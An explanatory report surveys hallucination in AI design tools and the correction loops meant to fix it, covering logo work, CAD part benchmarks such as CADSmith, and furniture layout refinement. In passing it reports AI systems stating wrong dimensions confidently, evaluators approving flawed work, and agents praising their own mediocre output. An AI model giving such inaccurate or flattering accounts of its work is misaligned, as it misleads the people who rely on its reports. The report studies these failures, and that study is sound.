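# Hallucination in AI design tools and the agents that try to correct it

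## What counts as a hallucination in design, and how a correction agent works

Design tools built on large language models turn a written request into a logo, a machine part, a room layout, a set of slides or a web page. The output often looks finished but is unusable. A hallucination in design is output that looks plausible but is physically impossible, factually invented, contrary to the brief (the client's statement of what the design must do) or incoherent in style. Many tools add a correction agent, a second step that inspects the draft for these faults and revises it.

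Pathak (2026) described a design job that went wrong in *I asked Claude to help me design a logo*, published in October 2026 by the technology site Android Authority. Pathak used Claude, a commercial language model, to prepare a logo and an outdoor sign for a dental practice in India while the regular designer was away. Claude received the practice's lettering as a vector file, a rough sketch of a tooth with a letter T worked into it, and a detailed prompt. After about an hour of changes, the logo and a mock-up of the sign looked good on screen, and both went to the designer and the sign maker.

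The lettering was too small and too thin for the sign. Claude could not make it heavier while keeping its character, and its attempts rounded off the sharp edges of the letters. It had also written fabrication instructions for both cut-out and embossed letters. The technical dimensions were badly wrong, but Claude stated them without hedging. When the designer zoomed in on the logo file, she found jagged edges. Two days of prompting failed to smooth the curve at the crown of the tooth, and the results got worse as the conversation grew longer. The shape was good enough for an Instagram logo, but not for printing four feet tall. In about an hour, the designer talked to the technician, thickened the letters by hand and traced a new tooth from anatomical drawings.

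This is one customer's account of one job, but the faults it describes are typical in that nobody noticed them until somebody compared the file with something outside the conversation, such as the size of the board or the outline at full scale.

### Why the usual definition is too narrow

Language model researchers normally divide hallucinations into two types, and *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world, for example by giving a false date or a made-up citation. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the input, for example by ignoring part of a question or contradicting the supplied text. Both definitions require something to compare the output with.

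A design brief specifies only part of the result. Thousands of different chairs could satisfy a brief for an office chair. The designer's job is to add what the client did not specify, so adding something is not in itself a fault. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) acknowledges a "gray zone" in creative work and distinguishes creativity from hallucination largely by whether the invention was intended. That distinction is of little use to a checker, because it has only the draft to go on.

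A more practical test is whether the prompt permits the departure. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a workable repair improvised from the few tools that a prompt allows with a call to a software function that does not exist. Both answers are unusual, so a benchmark that rewards only unusualness scores them alike. Tang and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and scored each answer once for novelty within the limits of the prompt and once for unsupported content. The two scores mostly moved in opposite directions, and 22 of the 23 correlations that remained after statistical controls were negative. If imagination and hallucination were one tendency, the scores should have risen together.

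Some of this could be an artefact of the scoring, since an answer earns full credit for imagination only if it passes a check for support. Tang and colleagues tried to rule that out by controlling for the measurements that fed both scores and keeping only the correlations that remained. The tasks were stories, code, hypotheses and puzzles, with no drawings or machine parts, and the relation is only a correlation. Still, it weakens the common worry that a model has to hallucinate to be inventive, and the related worry that enforcing constraints must make designs dull.

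### Four kinds of error

Impossible geometry is the easiest kind of hallucination to define. A model can write a program for a wheel assembly in which the axle runs straight through a supporting arm that has no hole in it. The program runs and the picture may look right, but nobody could build the assembly. In *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark of designs with several components, programs from Claude Opus 4.7 ran successfully in 76% of 106 cases but produced valid geometry in only 58%. The engineering designs in *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) failed most often because they extended outside the permitted space or consisted of disconnected parts.

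Designs without geometry can be impossible in much the same way. *Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026) gives the example of a card game set in a haunted manor, with ghost cards, a "fear mechanic" and a treasure to escape with. The description reads well but omits which cards the players start with, how they get more, and what ends the game, so nobody could play it.

Invented facts in technical work correspond to factuality hallucinations in the usual scheme. A tool might give an alloy a strength that no data sheet supports, or state that a bracket complies with a standard when it does not. Joseph (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, singles out material properties and compliance claims because mistakes in them lead to unsafe products and expensive redesign. The dimensions that Claude gave the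 sign fabricator are also invented facts.

Ignored instructions are harder to spot, because every object in the picture may be sound. During the public consultations described in *WeDesign* (2025), residents asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "wheelchair-friendly benches" and got wheelchairs scattered about the scene, which matched the words of the request but missed its purpose. Stable Diffusion is not a language model, but the fault is the same. Prompts with many requirements often produced cluttered or surreal images.

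Incoherent or generic style is the least settled of the four. Incoherence means that the parts do not belong together, as when a tool asked for a heavier version of a sharp-edged wordmark returns rounded letters. Generic style means that the result looks like everyone else's. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, lists purple gradients over white cards among the signs of a machine-made web page. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, call the underlying condition design fixation, a restricted search of the possible designs that leads to repetitive or constrained results. A generic page contains no false claims and may satisfy every line of the brief, so calling it a "hallucination" stretches the word a lot. It belongs in the list because a client may still reject it and correction agents try to fix it. Early in a project,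 though, an odd or mistaken output can be a useful source of ideas.

### The correction loop

A correction agent works in a cycle. A model called the generator drafts the design. A checker, which may be another model or an ordinary program, compares the draft with the constraints the design must meet, such as a dimension, an unobstructed doorway or a requirement in the brief. If the checker rejects the draft, it returns a critique that ideally names the fault and its location. A reviser, often the generator again, changes the draft, and the checker examines the new version.

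A correction loop can stop when the checker accepts the draft, but that may never happen, so developers also set a maximum number of rounds. In *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes a specification of a machine's parts and how they join, and a validator sends back a list of errors. If the specification is still invalid after the last permitted round, the program reports an error and delivers nothing. This makes sense when an invalid assembly is useless. An engineer at Anthropic ran between 5 and 15 rounds for each web page and regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a reason to keep every version and choose among them afterwards.

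A checker can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance, it passes a faulty draft. The Anthropic engineer saw this in early trials on complete applications, where the evaluating model identified real problems and then approved the work anyway. In a false rejection, the checker rejects a sound draft, and the reviser may then introduce a fault while trying to fix it. The loop's records contain only the checker's verdicts, so neither mistake shows up in them. Measuring a correction agent therefore requires a person or model that took no part in the correction to score the results.

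### Where a checker gets its evidence

How often a checker makes these mistakes depends heavily on whether it uses exact computation, retrieved documents, or a model's opinion of a text or a render. A render is the picture that software produces from a design's code or data.

Exact computation suits anything a program can measure. Dong and colleagues require every part to be a valid solid with positive volume, every joint to be geometrically possible, all parts to connect, and no two parts to overlap where they should not. The axle running through solid metal fails the overlap test regardless of how the picture looks. The same approach works outside geometry if somebody writes the rules down. Cheung encodes each board game as a form with required fields and adds a table of dependencies, so a deck-building game fails the check if its component list contains no cards.

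This kind of program tests only the rules it contains, so a design can pass every structural test and still be a poor game. Cheung ran an ablation on 120 game designs, removing components of the system to measure what each contributed. Checking against the form eliminated structural errors, but the largest gains in fun and strategic depth, as scored by a language model, came from dividing the work among specialised agents.

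A correction agent can check factual claims against retrieved documents. In the system that Joseph describes, the model drafts an answer from engineering standards, design files and simulation reports. It then turns each factual claim in the draft into a question and answers it from the documents. When confidence in an answer is low, the system searches for more documents and tries again, and it flags any claim it still cannot verify for human review. On a measure of factual consistency, combining retrieval with self-questioning scored 71.4, against 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for a model that questioned itself from memory. Self-questioning from memory is weak here because a model that has learned a wrong value may repeat it when asked to verify it. The combined system still makes errors, 8% of which Joseph attributes to outdated standards and 6% to misread design data.

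A model's judgment is the only evidence that can cover every aspect of a design, including whether a page looks coherent or a bench would suit a wheelchair user. The model may assess the design's text or code, or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, may assess a render. These checks are imprecise. *CADSmith* (2026) argues that exact measurement is needed because a part whose overall dimensions are off by a few millimetres can look correct but be useless, and image-based scores cannot detect errors that small.

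Judgments based on opinion also tend to be lenient. The engineer at Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Having a separate model judge the work helped, mainly because it is easier to tune a separate judge to be sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. The judge still needed several rounds of adjustment, and it could click through the live page before grading instead of relying on a picture alone.

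### Revision without outside evidence

The simplest correction agent uses a single model for everything and gives it no new information. The familiar version of this method comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and comments in view. It stops when its feedback indicates that no more work is needed, or after four rounds. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of the time.

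Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%, because in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good, even though many of the answers were wrong. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also tested how much the critique itself helped. On a task that involved making computer code run faster, ChatGPT scored 23.9 with no revision, 24.8 when it revised without feedback, 26.0 with vague feedback and 27.5 with specific feedback. About a quarter of the 3.6-point gain therefore came from trying again without any feedback.

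Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged the method in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They pointed out that some reported successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which protected right answers from being changed. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

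Huang and colleagues also object to the result on one Self-Refine task, which was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. This is close to satisfying a design brief with many requirements. Madaan and colleagues had reported that the correction loop raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues rewrote the opening prompt to state the requirements more fully and got 81.8% from a single attempt. Running the loop on those better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. The loop had largely been supplying instructions that the first prompt left out. A fair trial of a correction agent must therefore give the generator the full brief from the start.

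Results with newer models are somewhat different. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, again with no outside information. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, and revision changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so it ended slightly worse off. Across the subtasks of that benchmark, the gain was larger where answers were easier to verify.

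Haiku also got worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue and many clues are acceptable. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns. The other four models did not have this problem, so Stav and colleagues treat it as a quirk of one model on one task. It is still worrying for design, because most briefs also have many acceptable answers. The study did not cover open-ended writing or code.

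Finding a fault and repairing it are also fairly separate skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest model tested, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5. A Claude model detected just 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so it must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again without locating the mistake.

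### When the same checker helps and when it does nothing

A little arithmetic shows how these rates combine. The figures below are this report's own illustration and come from no experiment. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *r* the share of those that the checker flags, and *s* the share of flagged faults that the reviser repairs. Let *a* be the share of sound drafts that the checker wrongly flags, and *d* the share of those that the reviser damages. After one round the faulty share is

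*p*(1 − *rs*) + (1 − *p*)*ad*

The first term counts surviving faults and the second counts new ones. Suppose *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.7, *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, and the same checker and reviser are used with a weak generator, with 30% faulty drafts, and a strong one, with 5%.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty at the start | 300 | 50 |
| Faults repaired | 168 | 28 |
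| Sound drafts damaged | 21 | 28.5 |
| Faulty after one round | 153 | 50.5 |

The weak generator's faulty share falls by nearly half, from 0.30 to 0.153, while the strong generator's rises slightly, from 0.05 to 0.0505. The checker is the same in both cases, but the strong generator gives it fewer faults to fix and more sound drafts to spoil. Repairs and new faults balance when *p* equals *ad*/(*rs* + *ad*), which is about 5.1% with these numbers. Below that level, the correction agent adds more faults than it removes.

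In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equation of the same form for repeated rounds. It uses the chance that a right answer stays right (1 − *ad* in the notation above) and the chance that a wrong one becomes right (*rs*). If both stay constant, accuracy approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started, and that limit is 100% only if the process never spoils a right answer. In the illustration, the weak generator's faulty share would fall from 15.3% after one round to 9.3% after two and 6.8% after three, but never below 5.1%. Yang and colleagues found that curves predicted from a single round closely matched five rounds of actual revision on eight models and eight sets of questions.

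Measured rates can be much less favourable than the invented ones. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models check and revise their own answers to questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The models flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers but also 25.1% of the right ones. The whole process corrected 10.8% of the answers that began wrong and introduced errors into 3.9% of those that began right. At these rates, one round of the process reduces errors only if the generator is wrong more than about 27% of the time.

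The rates can also change between rounds. Samanta and colleagues found that the models became steadily worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on. This may be partly a selection effect. Accepted answers leave their loop, so the right answers that remain include those the checker has already misjudged. Yang and colleagues avoid this effect by putting every question through every round. Most design tools are closer to Samanta and colleagues' procedure, because they stop once the checker accepts an answer.

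The break-even point also moves whenever a better generator comes out. The engineer at Anthropic found this when moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The new generator could often do without help what had previously needed the evaluator, and on those tasks the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead". The evaluator was still worth its cost on the parts of a job at the edge of the generator's ability. In one comparison, on an application for making video games, the full system of planner, generator and evaluator cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent.

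## Checking the measurements and shape of generated mechanical parts

Mechanical parts are easier to check than most designs because software can measure their length, volume and holes exactly, and the brief usually specifies many of these measurements. A part can still be useless even if it matches every figure the checker measures.

### How a model builds a part

In most of these systems, the language model writes a short program, often in Python with the CadQuery library, that lists the steps an engineer would take in computer-aided design (CAD) software: draw a rectangle, extrude it into a plate, select the top face, and cut a hole near each corner. A geometry kernel, the software that computes solid shapes, then carries out these steps to produce the shape. CadQuery's kernel, OpenCASCADE, stores a solid as the faces, edges and vertices that enclose it.

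Dimensions go wrong partly because requests leave them out. A request for a plate with mounting holes may not include the thickness or hole diameter. The program cannot run without these numbers, so the model supplies its own, and the finished part doesn't show which dimensions came from the customer. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), most systems that write CadQuery code make a single attempt, and those that revise their code treat the request as a fixed specification and correct the part afterwards. The paper describes an agent that looks for gaps in the description and fills them before writing code.

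Correct dimensions do not guarantee the right shape either. *Pointer-CAD v2* (2026) reports that an earlier method, CADmium, followed the stated dimensions but left out features or built them wrongly, while the original Pointer-CAD produced plausible shapes with small errors in size.

Language models can misuse CadQuery commands because each command acts on whatever the previous one left selected. A command to cut a hole gives a diameter but not the face to cut, so an earlier selection mistake can put the hole in the wrong place even though the program runs normally. *CADDesigner* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this hidden state makes the code hard for language models to write, and introduces a layer over CadQuery in which each command specifies the objects it works on. On 200 test parts, the same agent eventually produced a valid model for every part with the new layer, compared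 with 87.5% with ordinary CadQuery. Ordinary CadQuery code ran on the first attempt slightly more often (50% against 46%), so the new layer's advantage came during correction.

Without documentation for the commands, the agent produced no valid models. This is less surprising given that Fan and colleagues created the commands themselves, so language models would have seen little of them in training.

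Some failures produce no error message. Dong and colleagues report that OpenCASCADE leaves solids as separate bodies if they only touch, and that the program can record a hole where a cut failed. *CADEngBench* (2026) describes parts that look right but have a named dimension that controls the wrong feature, a fault that appears only when somebody edits the part.

### Two early loops that checked pictures

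The first correction agents for CAD judged a part by its appearance instead of measuring it. In *Query2CAD* (Badagabettu, Yarlagadda and Barati Farimani, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs for FreeCAD, an open-source CAD package. A vision-language model then scored how well a single picture of the result matched the request. If the score was below 0.9, GPT-4 Turbo received a caption of the picture, compared it with the request and changed the code.

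The success rate on 57 requests was 53.6% at the first attempt, 73.2% after one revision and 76.7% after two. A third revision did not raise it further. People could replace the automatic captions with their own, and Badagabettu and colleagues found that revision did not work very well with the automatic captions alone. An unknown share of the improvement therefore came from human help.

*Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024) describes CADCodeVerify, a method for checking and correcting parts without a person. The model writes two to five yes-or-no questions based on the request, then answers each one "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" from four pictures of the part. Every answer other than "Yes" becomes feedback for the next version, and the loop stops when all the answers are "Yes". With GPT-4, the distance between the generated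 and reference shapes was 7.3% lower than with earlier feedback methods, and the share of programs that ran improved by 5.5%.

Alrashedy and colleagues also tried feedback from exact measurements, as an upper limit on what correction could achieve. They took the target measurements from the finished reference part, which someone designing a new part would not have.

### How CADSmith checks a part

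*CADSmith*, from March 2026, checks generated parts against the request using both exact measurements and a picture. One of its test requests is for a flanged shaft coupling, which joins two rotating shafts. A hub 28 mm across and 40 mm long sits between two discs, each 50 mm across and 10 mm thick. Six 6.5 mm bolt holes lie on a circle 38 mm across. A 14 mm bore runs the full 60 mm length, with a slot 5 mm wide and 2.5 mm deep along one side.

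A planner first turns the request into a structured list of the three cylinders with their heights, the bore, the bolt holes, the slot and the overall size (50 by 50 by 60 mm). A coder then writes the CadQuery program. A keyword search supplies it with relevant material from a reference of 155 command entries and 28 worked examples. The executor, a program with no language model, runs the code and stops it if it has not finished after 60 seconds.

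If the code crashes, the inner loop begins. A model receives the failed code, the error message and any matching entries from a list of 25 common failures, such as a rounded edge whose radius is too large for the part. The model rewrites the code and the executor runs it again, up to three times.

If the code runs, the executor records the solid's volume, overall dimensions, centre of mass, and numbers of faces, edges and vertices. It also checks whether the solid is valid, which here means watertight. A validator, Claude Opus, then decides whether the part meets the request. It is a stronger model than Claude Sonnet, which writes the code. The validator receives the request, the code, the measurements and a picture of the part from three angles. For the coupling, its instructions would require it to count the bolt holes in the picture and compare the measured size with 50 by 50 by 60 mm.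 A part that is not watertight fails regardless of the validator's decision.

Rejected parts enter the outer loop. A refiner receives the validator's comments, including the numerical discrepancies. It also receives a history of earlier attempts so that it does not keep switching between the same two mistakes. From the third round, its instructions are to reconsider the whole construction instead of adjusting the same numbers. The loop ends when the validator accepts the part or after five rounds.

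### The results on 100 parts

The test set contained 100 requests, each with a reference part programmed by hand. Fifty were basic shapes such as boxes and cones, 25 were engineering parts such as brackets and gears, and 25 were complex parts that take between five and fifteen operations to build. Four measures compare the results with the references:

- The execution rate is the share of requests for which the code ran.
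- Volume overlap is the volume that the two parts share, divided by the volume that either of them occupies. A perfect match scores 1.
- Surface distance, usually called Chamfer distance, uses 10,000 points on each surface. It averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, so its unit is square millimetres.
- Surface match, or F1 score, combines the shares of points on each surface that lie within 1 mm of the other. A perfect match again scores 1.

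| | Single attempt | Pipeline without picture | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rate | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Median volume overlap | 0.8085 | 0.9563 | 0.9629 |
| Median surface match | 0.9707 | 0.9792 | 0.9846 |
| Median surface distance | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean surface distance | 28.37 | 18.19 | 0.74 |

The mean surface distance fell by a factor of 38 while the median hardly changed, so most of the improvement comes from a few very bad parts. These parts have a large effect on the mean because the distances are squared. A single part whose surface lay 50 mm from the reference would add 25 mm² to the mean of 100 parts.

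### How much of the improvement came from the loop

The validator accepted 88 of the 100 parts at the first check, so the outer loop revised only 12, each once or twice. The single attempt was one call to Claude Sonnet with a minimal prompt. It had no planner, documentation, crash repair or stronger model to judge the result, any of which could have helped. Revising 12 parts can move a median by at most 12 places in the ranking, so the higher median overlap probably comes more from better first drafts than from geometric correction. The loop could still account for much of the improvement in the worst parts. *CADSmith* does not include a version with the planner and documentation but no outer loop, which would have separated the effect of better first drafts from that of correction.

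Planning can produce gains of this kind. In *ARTISANCAD* (2026), a model writes a structured plan of parameters, ordered operations and dependencies before the CAD software builds anything. On 100 requests of intermediate detail, adding the plan cut mean surface distance from 14.83 to 9.88 (on a different scale from the figures above). The plan format also includes rules for verifying each step, so planning alone may not explain the gain. But more detailed requests without a structured plan reduced the distance almost as much, to 10.38. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in sentence writing, where a fuller prompt did better than a correction loop.

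The comparison without the picture is cleaner because it removes only one thing from the pipeline. On the 25 complex parts, mean surface distance rose from 1.42 to 49.68, but one part with its surface about 35 mm out of place could account for the entire rise. The surface match scores are stronger evidence. Their mean on the complex parts fell from 0.85 to 0.74, a total loss of about 2.75 across 25 parts. No part can lose more than 1, so at least three parts must have got worse. Some of that could still be chance, since a model can write different code each time it runs.

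*CADSmith* describes the versions with and without the picture as comparable on the simpler parts, but the means do not support this. If the overall mean is 18.19 and the complex quarter averages 49.68, the other parts must average between 7 and 8 without the picture, compared with about 0.5 with it. A few of the simpler parts probably went badly wrong too.

### Wrong parts with the right measurements

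The picture matters because a badly built part can have a plausible size and volume. Suppose a model puts the coupling's six bolt holes on a 40 mm circle instead of a 38 mm one. The bolts would no longer line up with the neighbouring part, but none of the executor's measurements would reveal the mistake. The overall size, volume, centre of mass and numbers of faces, edges and vertices would stay the same. The validator would have to notice the wrong number in the code or a 1 mm shift in the picture.

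Leaving out the slot would not change the overall size either. It would change the volume by less than 2% and reduce the number of faces, but the request gives no volume or face count to check against.

One part in the test, the frame of a quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors), passed every check despite a serious fault. Small gaps separated the arms from the central hub, so the frame was not fit to manufacture. The validator accepted it at the first check, and it scored 0.985 for volume overlap and 0.963 for surface match. The three fixed views barely showed the gaps, and the watertightness test could not detect them because separate pieces can each be watertight. One possible cause of faults like this is the silent failure that Dong and colleagues describe, in which touching solids never join.

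Counting separate solids would have exposed the gaps, but the executor does not take that measurement. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write such checks for each part. Each check is a few lines of code that query the finished geometry, for example to confirm that it contains exactly one solid or has five cylindrical faces. In one run, a check showed that an attempt to join two pieces had left two separate solids, and the model moved them to overlap.

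Mallis and colleagues also ran the comparison that *CADSmith* lacks, giving the same model different kinds of feedback on the same 200 designs. They counted a part as correct only if it passed every test in a separate suite. Each design had two requests, a detailed one with exact dimensions and an abstract one without them.

| Model | Feedback | Detailed requests | Abstract requests |
|---|---|---|---|
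| GPT-5.2 | Crash messages | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Crash messages and pictures | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Own tests | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Own tests and logged measurements | 51.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Crash messages | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own tests | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own tests and logged measurements | 62.5% | 81.0% |

Pictures made almost no difference to GPT-5.2. Tests helped both models, but they helped Claude more, especially when the program also printed measurements at intermediate stages. Claude's gain may be somewhat inflated, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the suites that scored the parts, and a model is likely to check for the same things when making a part as when writing the suite that scores it.

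The result for pictures seems to contradict *CADSmith*, but differences between the two tests could explain this. More than 90% of the 200 designs use only basic shapes and simple extrusions, while the picture in CADSmith helped most on complex parts. CADSmith also showed its picture to a separate, stronger model. Fan and colleagues got mixed results when they removed visual feedback from their agent. Average volume overlap fell from 0.304 to 0.252, but surface distance improved slightly, from 0.124 to 0.119.

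Surface distance is a fairly poor guide to whether a part is right. Five experts, who agreed only moderately with one another, judged whether 125 generated parts matched their requests, and Mallis and colleagues calculated how often each measure would rank a matching part above a non-matching one. Guessing would score 0.5. The score based on tests reached 0.848, a vision-language model 0.680 and surface distance 0.674. One reason is that many different shapes can satisfy a loosely worded request, and surface distance penalises all but one of them. This matters less for the CADSmith requests, which specify dimensions and positions.

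Tests can also miss faults. Mallis and colleagues improved their scoring suites by running them on deliberately damaged parts and adding tests for any damage the suites missed. On a new set of damaged parts, the improved suites caught 73% of the faults for abstract requests and 79% for detailed ones. A model that writes tests for its own part may do worse, because if it misreads the request, the part and the tests can share the same mistake. Adding other kinds of measurement can catch some of the missed faults. *CAD-from-Code* (2026) includes contact between parts in its automatic checks, and *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) adds simulated loads.

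Measuring tools can do more when the target shape is already available. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds an existing 3D surface as a CAD program and has tools to display the shape and detect its features. On 23 parts it scored 0.933. The same model in a general-purpose coding agent scored 0.790, even with the better of two attempts, and returned nothing for two of the parts. Reconstruction from pictures is much harder. No frontier model on the same benchmark's leaderboard scores above 0.59 when given four rendered views.

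### Measured feedback with and without a visual critic

*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) compared two correction loops across seven models and 97 simple parts. The models filled in a form with the part's type, dimensions and holes, and an ordinary program built the shape. The models could revise the form up to three times, and the system kept the version with the best score.

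The first loop, IterTracer, calculates its feedback from the form and a rendered image. This feedback includes, for example, the fraction of holes visible from above and how close the holes come to the edge. The second loop, IterVision, keeps this feedback and adds comments from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model. The experiment therefore tests whether a visual critic adds anything to measurement, but not how the critic would perform alone.

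The four best models scored between 0.885 and 0.890 with IterTracer and between 0.842 and 0.850 with IterVision. The lower scores don't show that the visual critic made the parts worse, because a fifth of the IterVision score is the critic's own rating, which was only 0.51 to 0.63 for these models. Their share of attempts that produced a usable 3D mesh was 99% with IterTracer and 98% to 100% with IterVision. For GLM-4.5, a weaker performer, it fell from 69% to 55%.

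The loops also differed in which revision scored highest. With measurements alone, the four leading models usually produced their best version at the first revision, and later versions scored lower on average. With the visual critic, the two leading models most often peaked at the second revision, and in about a third of cases at the third. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that written visual comments keep improvement going for longer. They may be right, but the critic's rating is part of the score and no outside judge scored the parts, so the later versions may have earned higher ratings from the critic without being better parts.

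A model's visual rating can rise even when most of its attempts fail to produce a mesh. The critic's rating of a model called INTELLECT rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, the largest rise of any model. Yet only 29% of INTELLECT's attempts produced a mesh, and it ranked last overall with a score of 0.401. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that its parts looked good in pictures despite failing the geometric checks. A simpler explanation may be that the critic's average covers mainly the attempts that worked, because a failed attempt leaves no mesh to render.

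IterTracer's calculated feedback can also penalize correct parts for their shape. One component of its visual score is the fraction of its bounding rectangle that a part fills when seen from above. A solid rectangular plate fills all of it, but an upright cylinder fills only 79%, because a circle does not reach the corners of a square. Under the published weights, this lowers a correct cylinder's overall score by about 0.026. Cylinders scored 0.04 to 0.07 below plates and brackets, so a substantial part of their apparent difficulty could come from the formula. A plate with a large opening also loses points, even if the customer asked for the opening.

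The revision prompt also included an instruction to add rounded edges to any part that had none, whether or not the request mentioned them. A correction agent that follows such a rule can add an unwanted feature and record it as an improvement.

### Training a model to decide when to stop

In all of these loops, a checker or a fixed limit ends the revisions. *IterCAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to decide when to stop. The model is given an engineering drawing with dimensions. In each of up to four turns, it writes out its reasoning, chooses REVISE or STOP, and gives the current CadQuery program.

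The training had three stages. The model first learned to write programs from 8,960 drawings. It then studied 22,000 examples of what to do with an existing program. Some contained faulty programs, which Wu and colleagues made by damaging correct ones in controlled ways, such as changing the number of holes or removing a cut, and paired with an explanation and a repair. Others contained correct programs, so that the model would learn to stop. In the last stage, the model practised complete sequences of revisions and received rewards mainly for the accuracy of the final part, with a smaller reward for stopping at the right time.

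The finished model, based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, reached an average volume overlap of 91.61%, and 99.33% of its programs ran. The best earlier method had an overlap of 80.71%. Wu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that explicit self-correction works better than a stronger single attempt, but their ablation suggests that most of the gain came from training. After the first training stage, the model's overlap was 57.42%. After all three stages, it reached 89.91% in a single attempt, already more than the earlier method. Letting it revise added 1.7 percentage points.

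Revision helped the worst parts more, reducing mean surface distance by 28%, from 0.749 to 0.539, and the median by 13%. The model revises using only the drawing, its previous code and its earlier reasoning, without a picture or measurements of the part it generated. This kind of self-correction often made untrained models worse. Average overlap rose with each turn, and 90.8% of the parts were finished by the second turn. The extra turns increased the average time per part from 0.34 to 0.40 seconds.

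## Checking furniture layouts one object at a time

A furniture layout is simpler to measure than a machine part, because most systems treat each item as a rectangle on a floor plan. Language models still get layouts wrong. For example, a model might furnish a bedroom with a bed, a wardrobe, a desk and a chest of drawers, all of normal size. If the wardrobe is 60 cm deep and the model places its centre 20 cm from the wall, 10 cm of it will be inside the wall. The chest might block the doorway or overlap the bed. Someone reading only the list of furniture would not notice these faults, because they are in the coordinates.

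The model writes each item as text, with a category, a position, a size and an angle. It can choose a wardrobe from general knowledge of bedrooms, but positioning it takes arithmetic on the walls, the doors and everything already in the room. A model that writes the whole layout in one pass doesn't check the result as it goes. *Agentic Designer* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places one item at a time and checks it before placing the next.

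### How the system places one object

Agentic Designer, published in July 2026, uses three separately trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as a generator, an evaluator and a refiner. They receive the room as a kind of program that lists the coordinates of its walls, doors and windows. The generator proposes an item. The evaluator then answers yes or no to whether the item partly crosses the room's boundary, lies completely outside it, collides with another item, or faces the wrong way. If any answer is yes, the refiner changes the item.

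Suppose the room already contains a bed and the generator proposes the wardrobe described above. The evaluator should answer yes to the first fault and no to the other three. The refiner receives these answers along with the proposal, the room and the earlier furniture. It can change the wardrobe's position, size or angle, but not what kind of object it is. Here it might move the wardrobe 10 cm into the room so that it stands flush with the wall. The system adds the corrected wardrobe to the layout, and the generator then uses that layout to propose the desk. The process ends when the generator produces a special "End" item.

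The evaluator doesn't report which wall the wardrobe crosses or by how much, so the refiner has to work that out from the coordinates. By default, the refiner gets only one attempt, and the system places the revised item without checking it again. None of the four faults specifically covers an item that stands inside the room but blocks a door.

### Training on disturbed layouts

Yang and colleagues made training examples by adding mistakes to layouts from InStruct, their own collection of 18,853 living rooms and bedrooms based on real floor plans. They randomly moved or rotated an item in a finished layout so that it broke one of the rules. The evaluator learned to name the faults in the disturbed item, and the refiner learned to put the item back where it had been. Wu and colleagues trained IterCAD in a similar way, on damaged programs for machine parts.

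Randomly displacing furniture is an easy way to get thousands of labelled errors, but these may not resemble the generator's own mistakes. A generator trained on real rooms is more likely to put a sofa slightly too close to a wall than to leave it at a strange angle in the middle of the floor.

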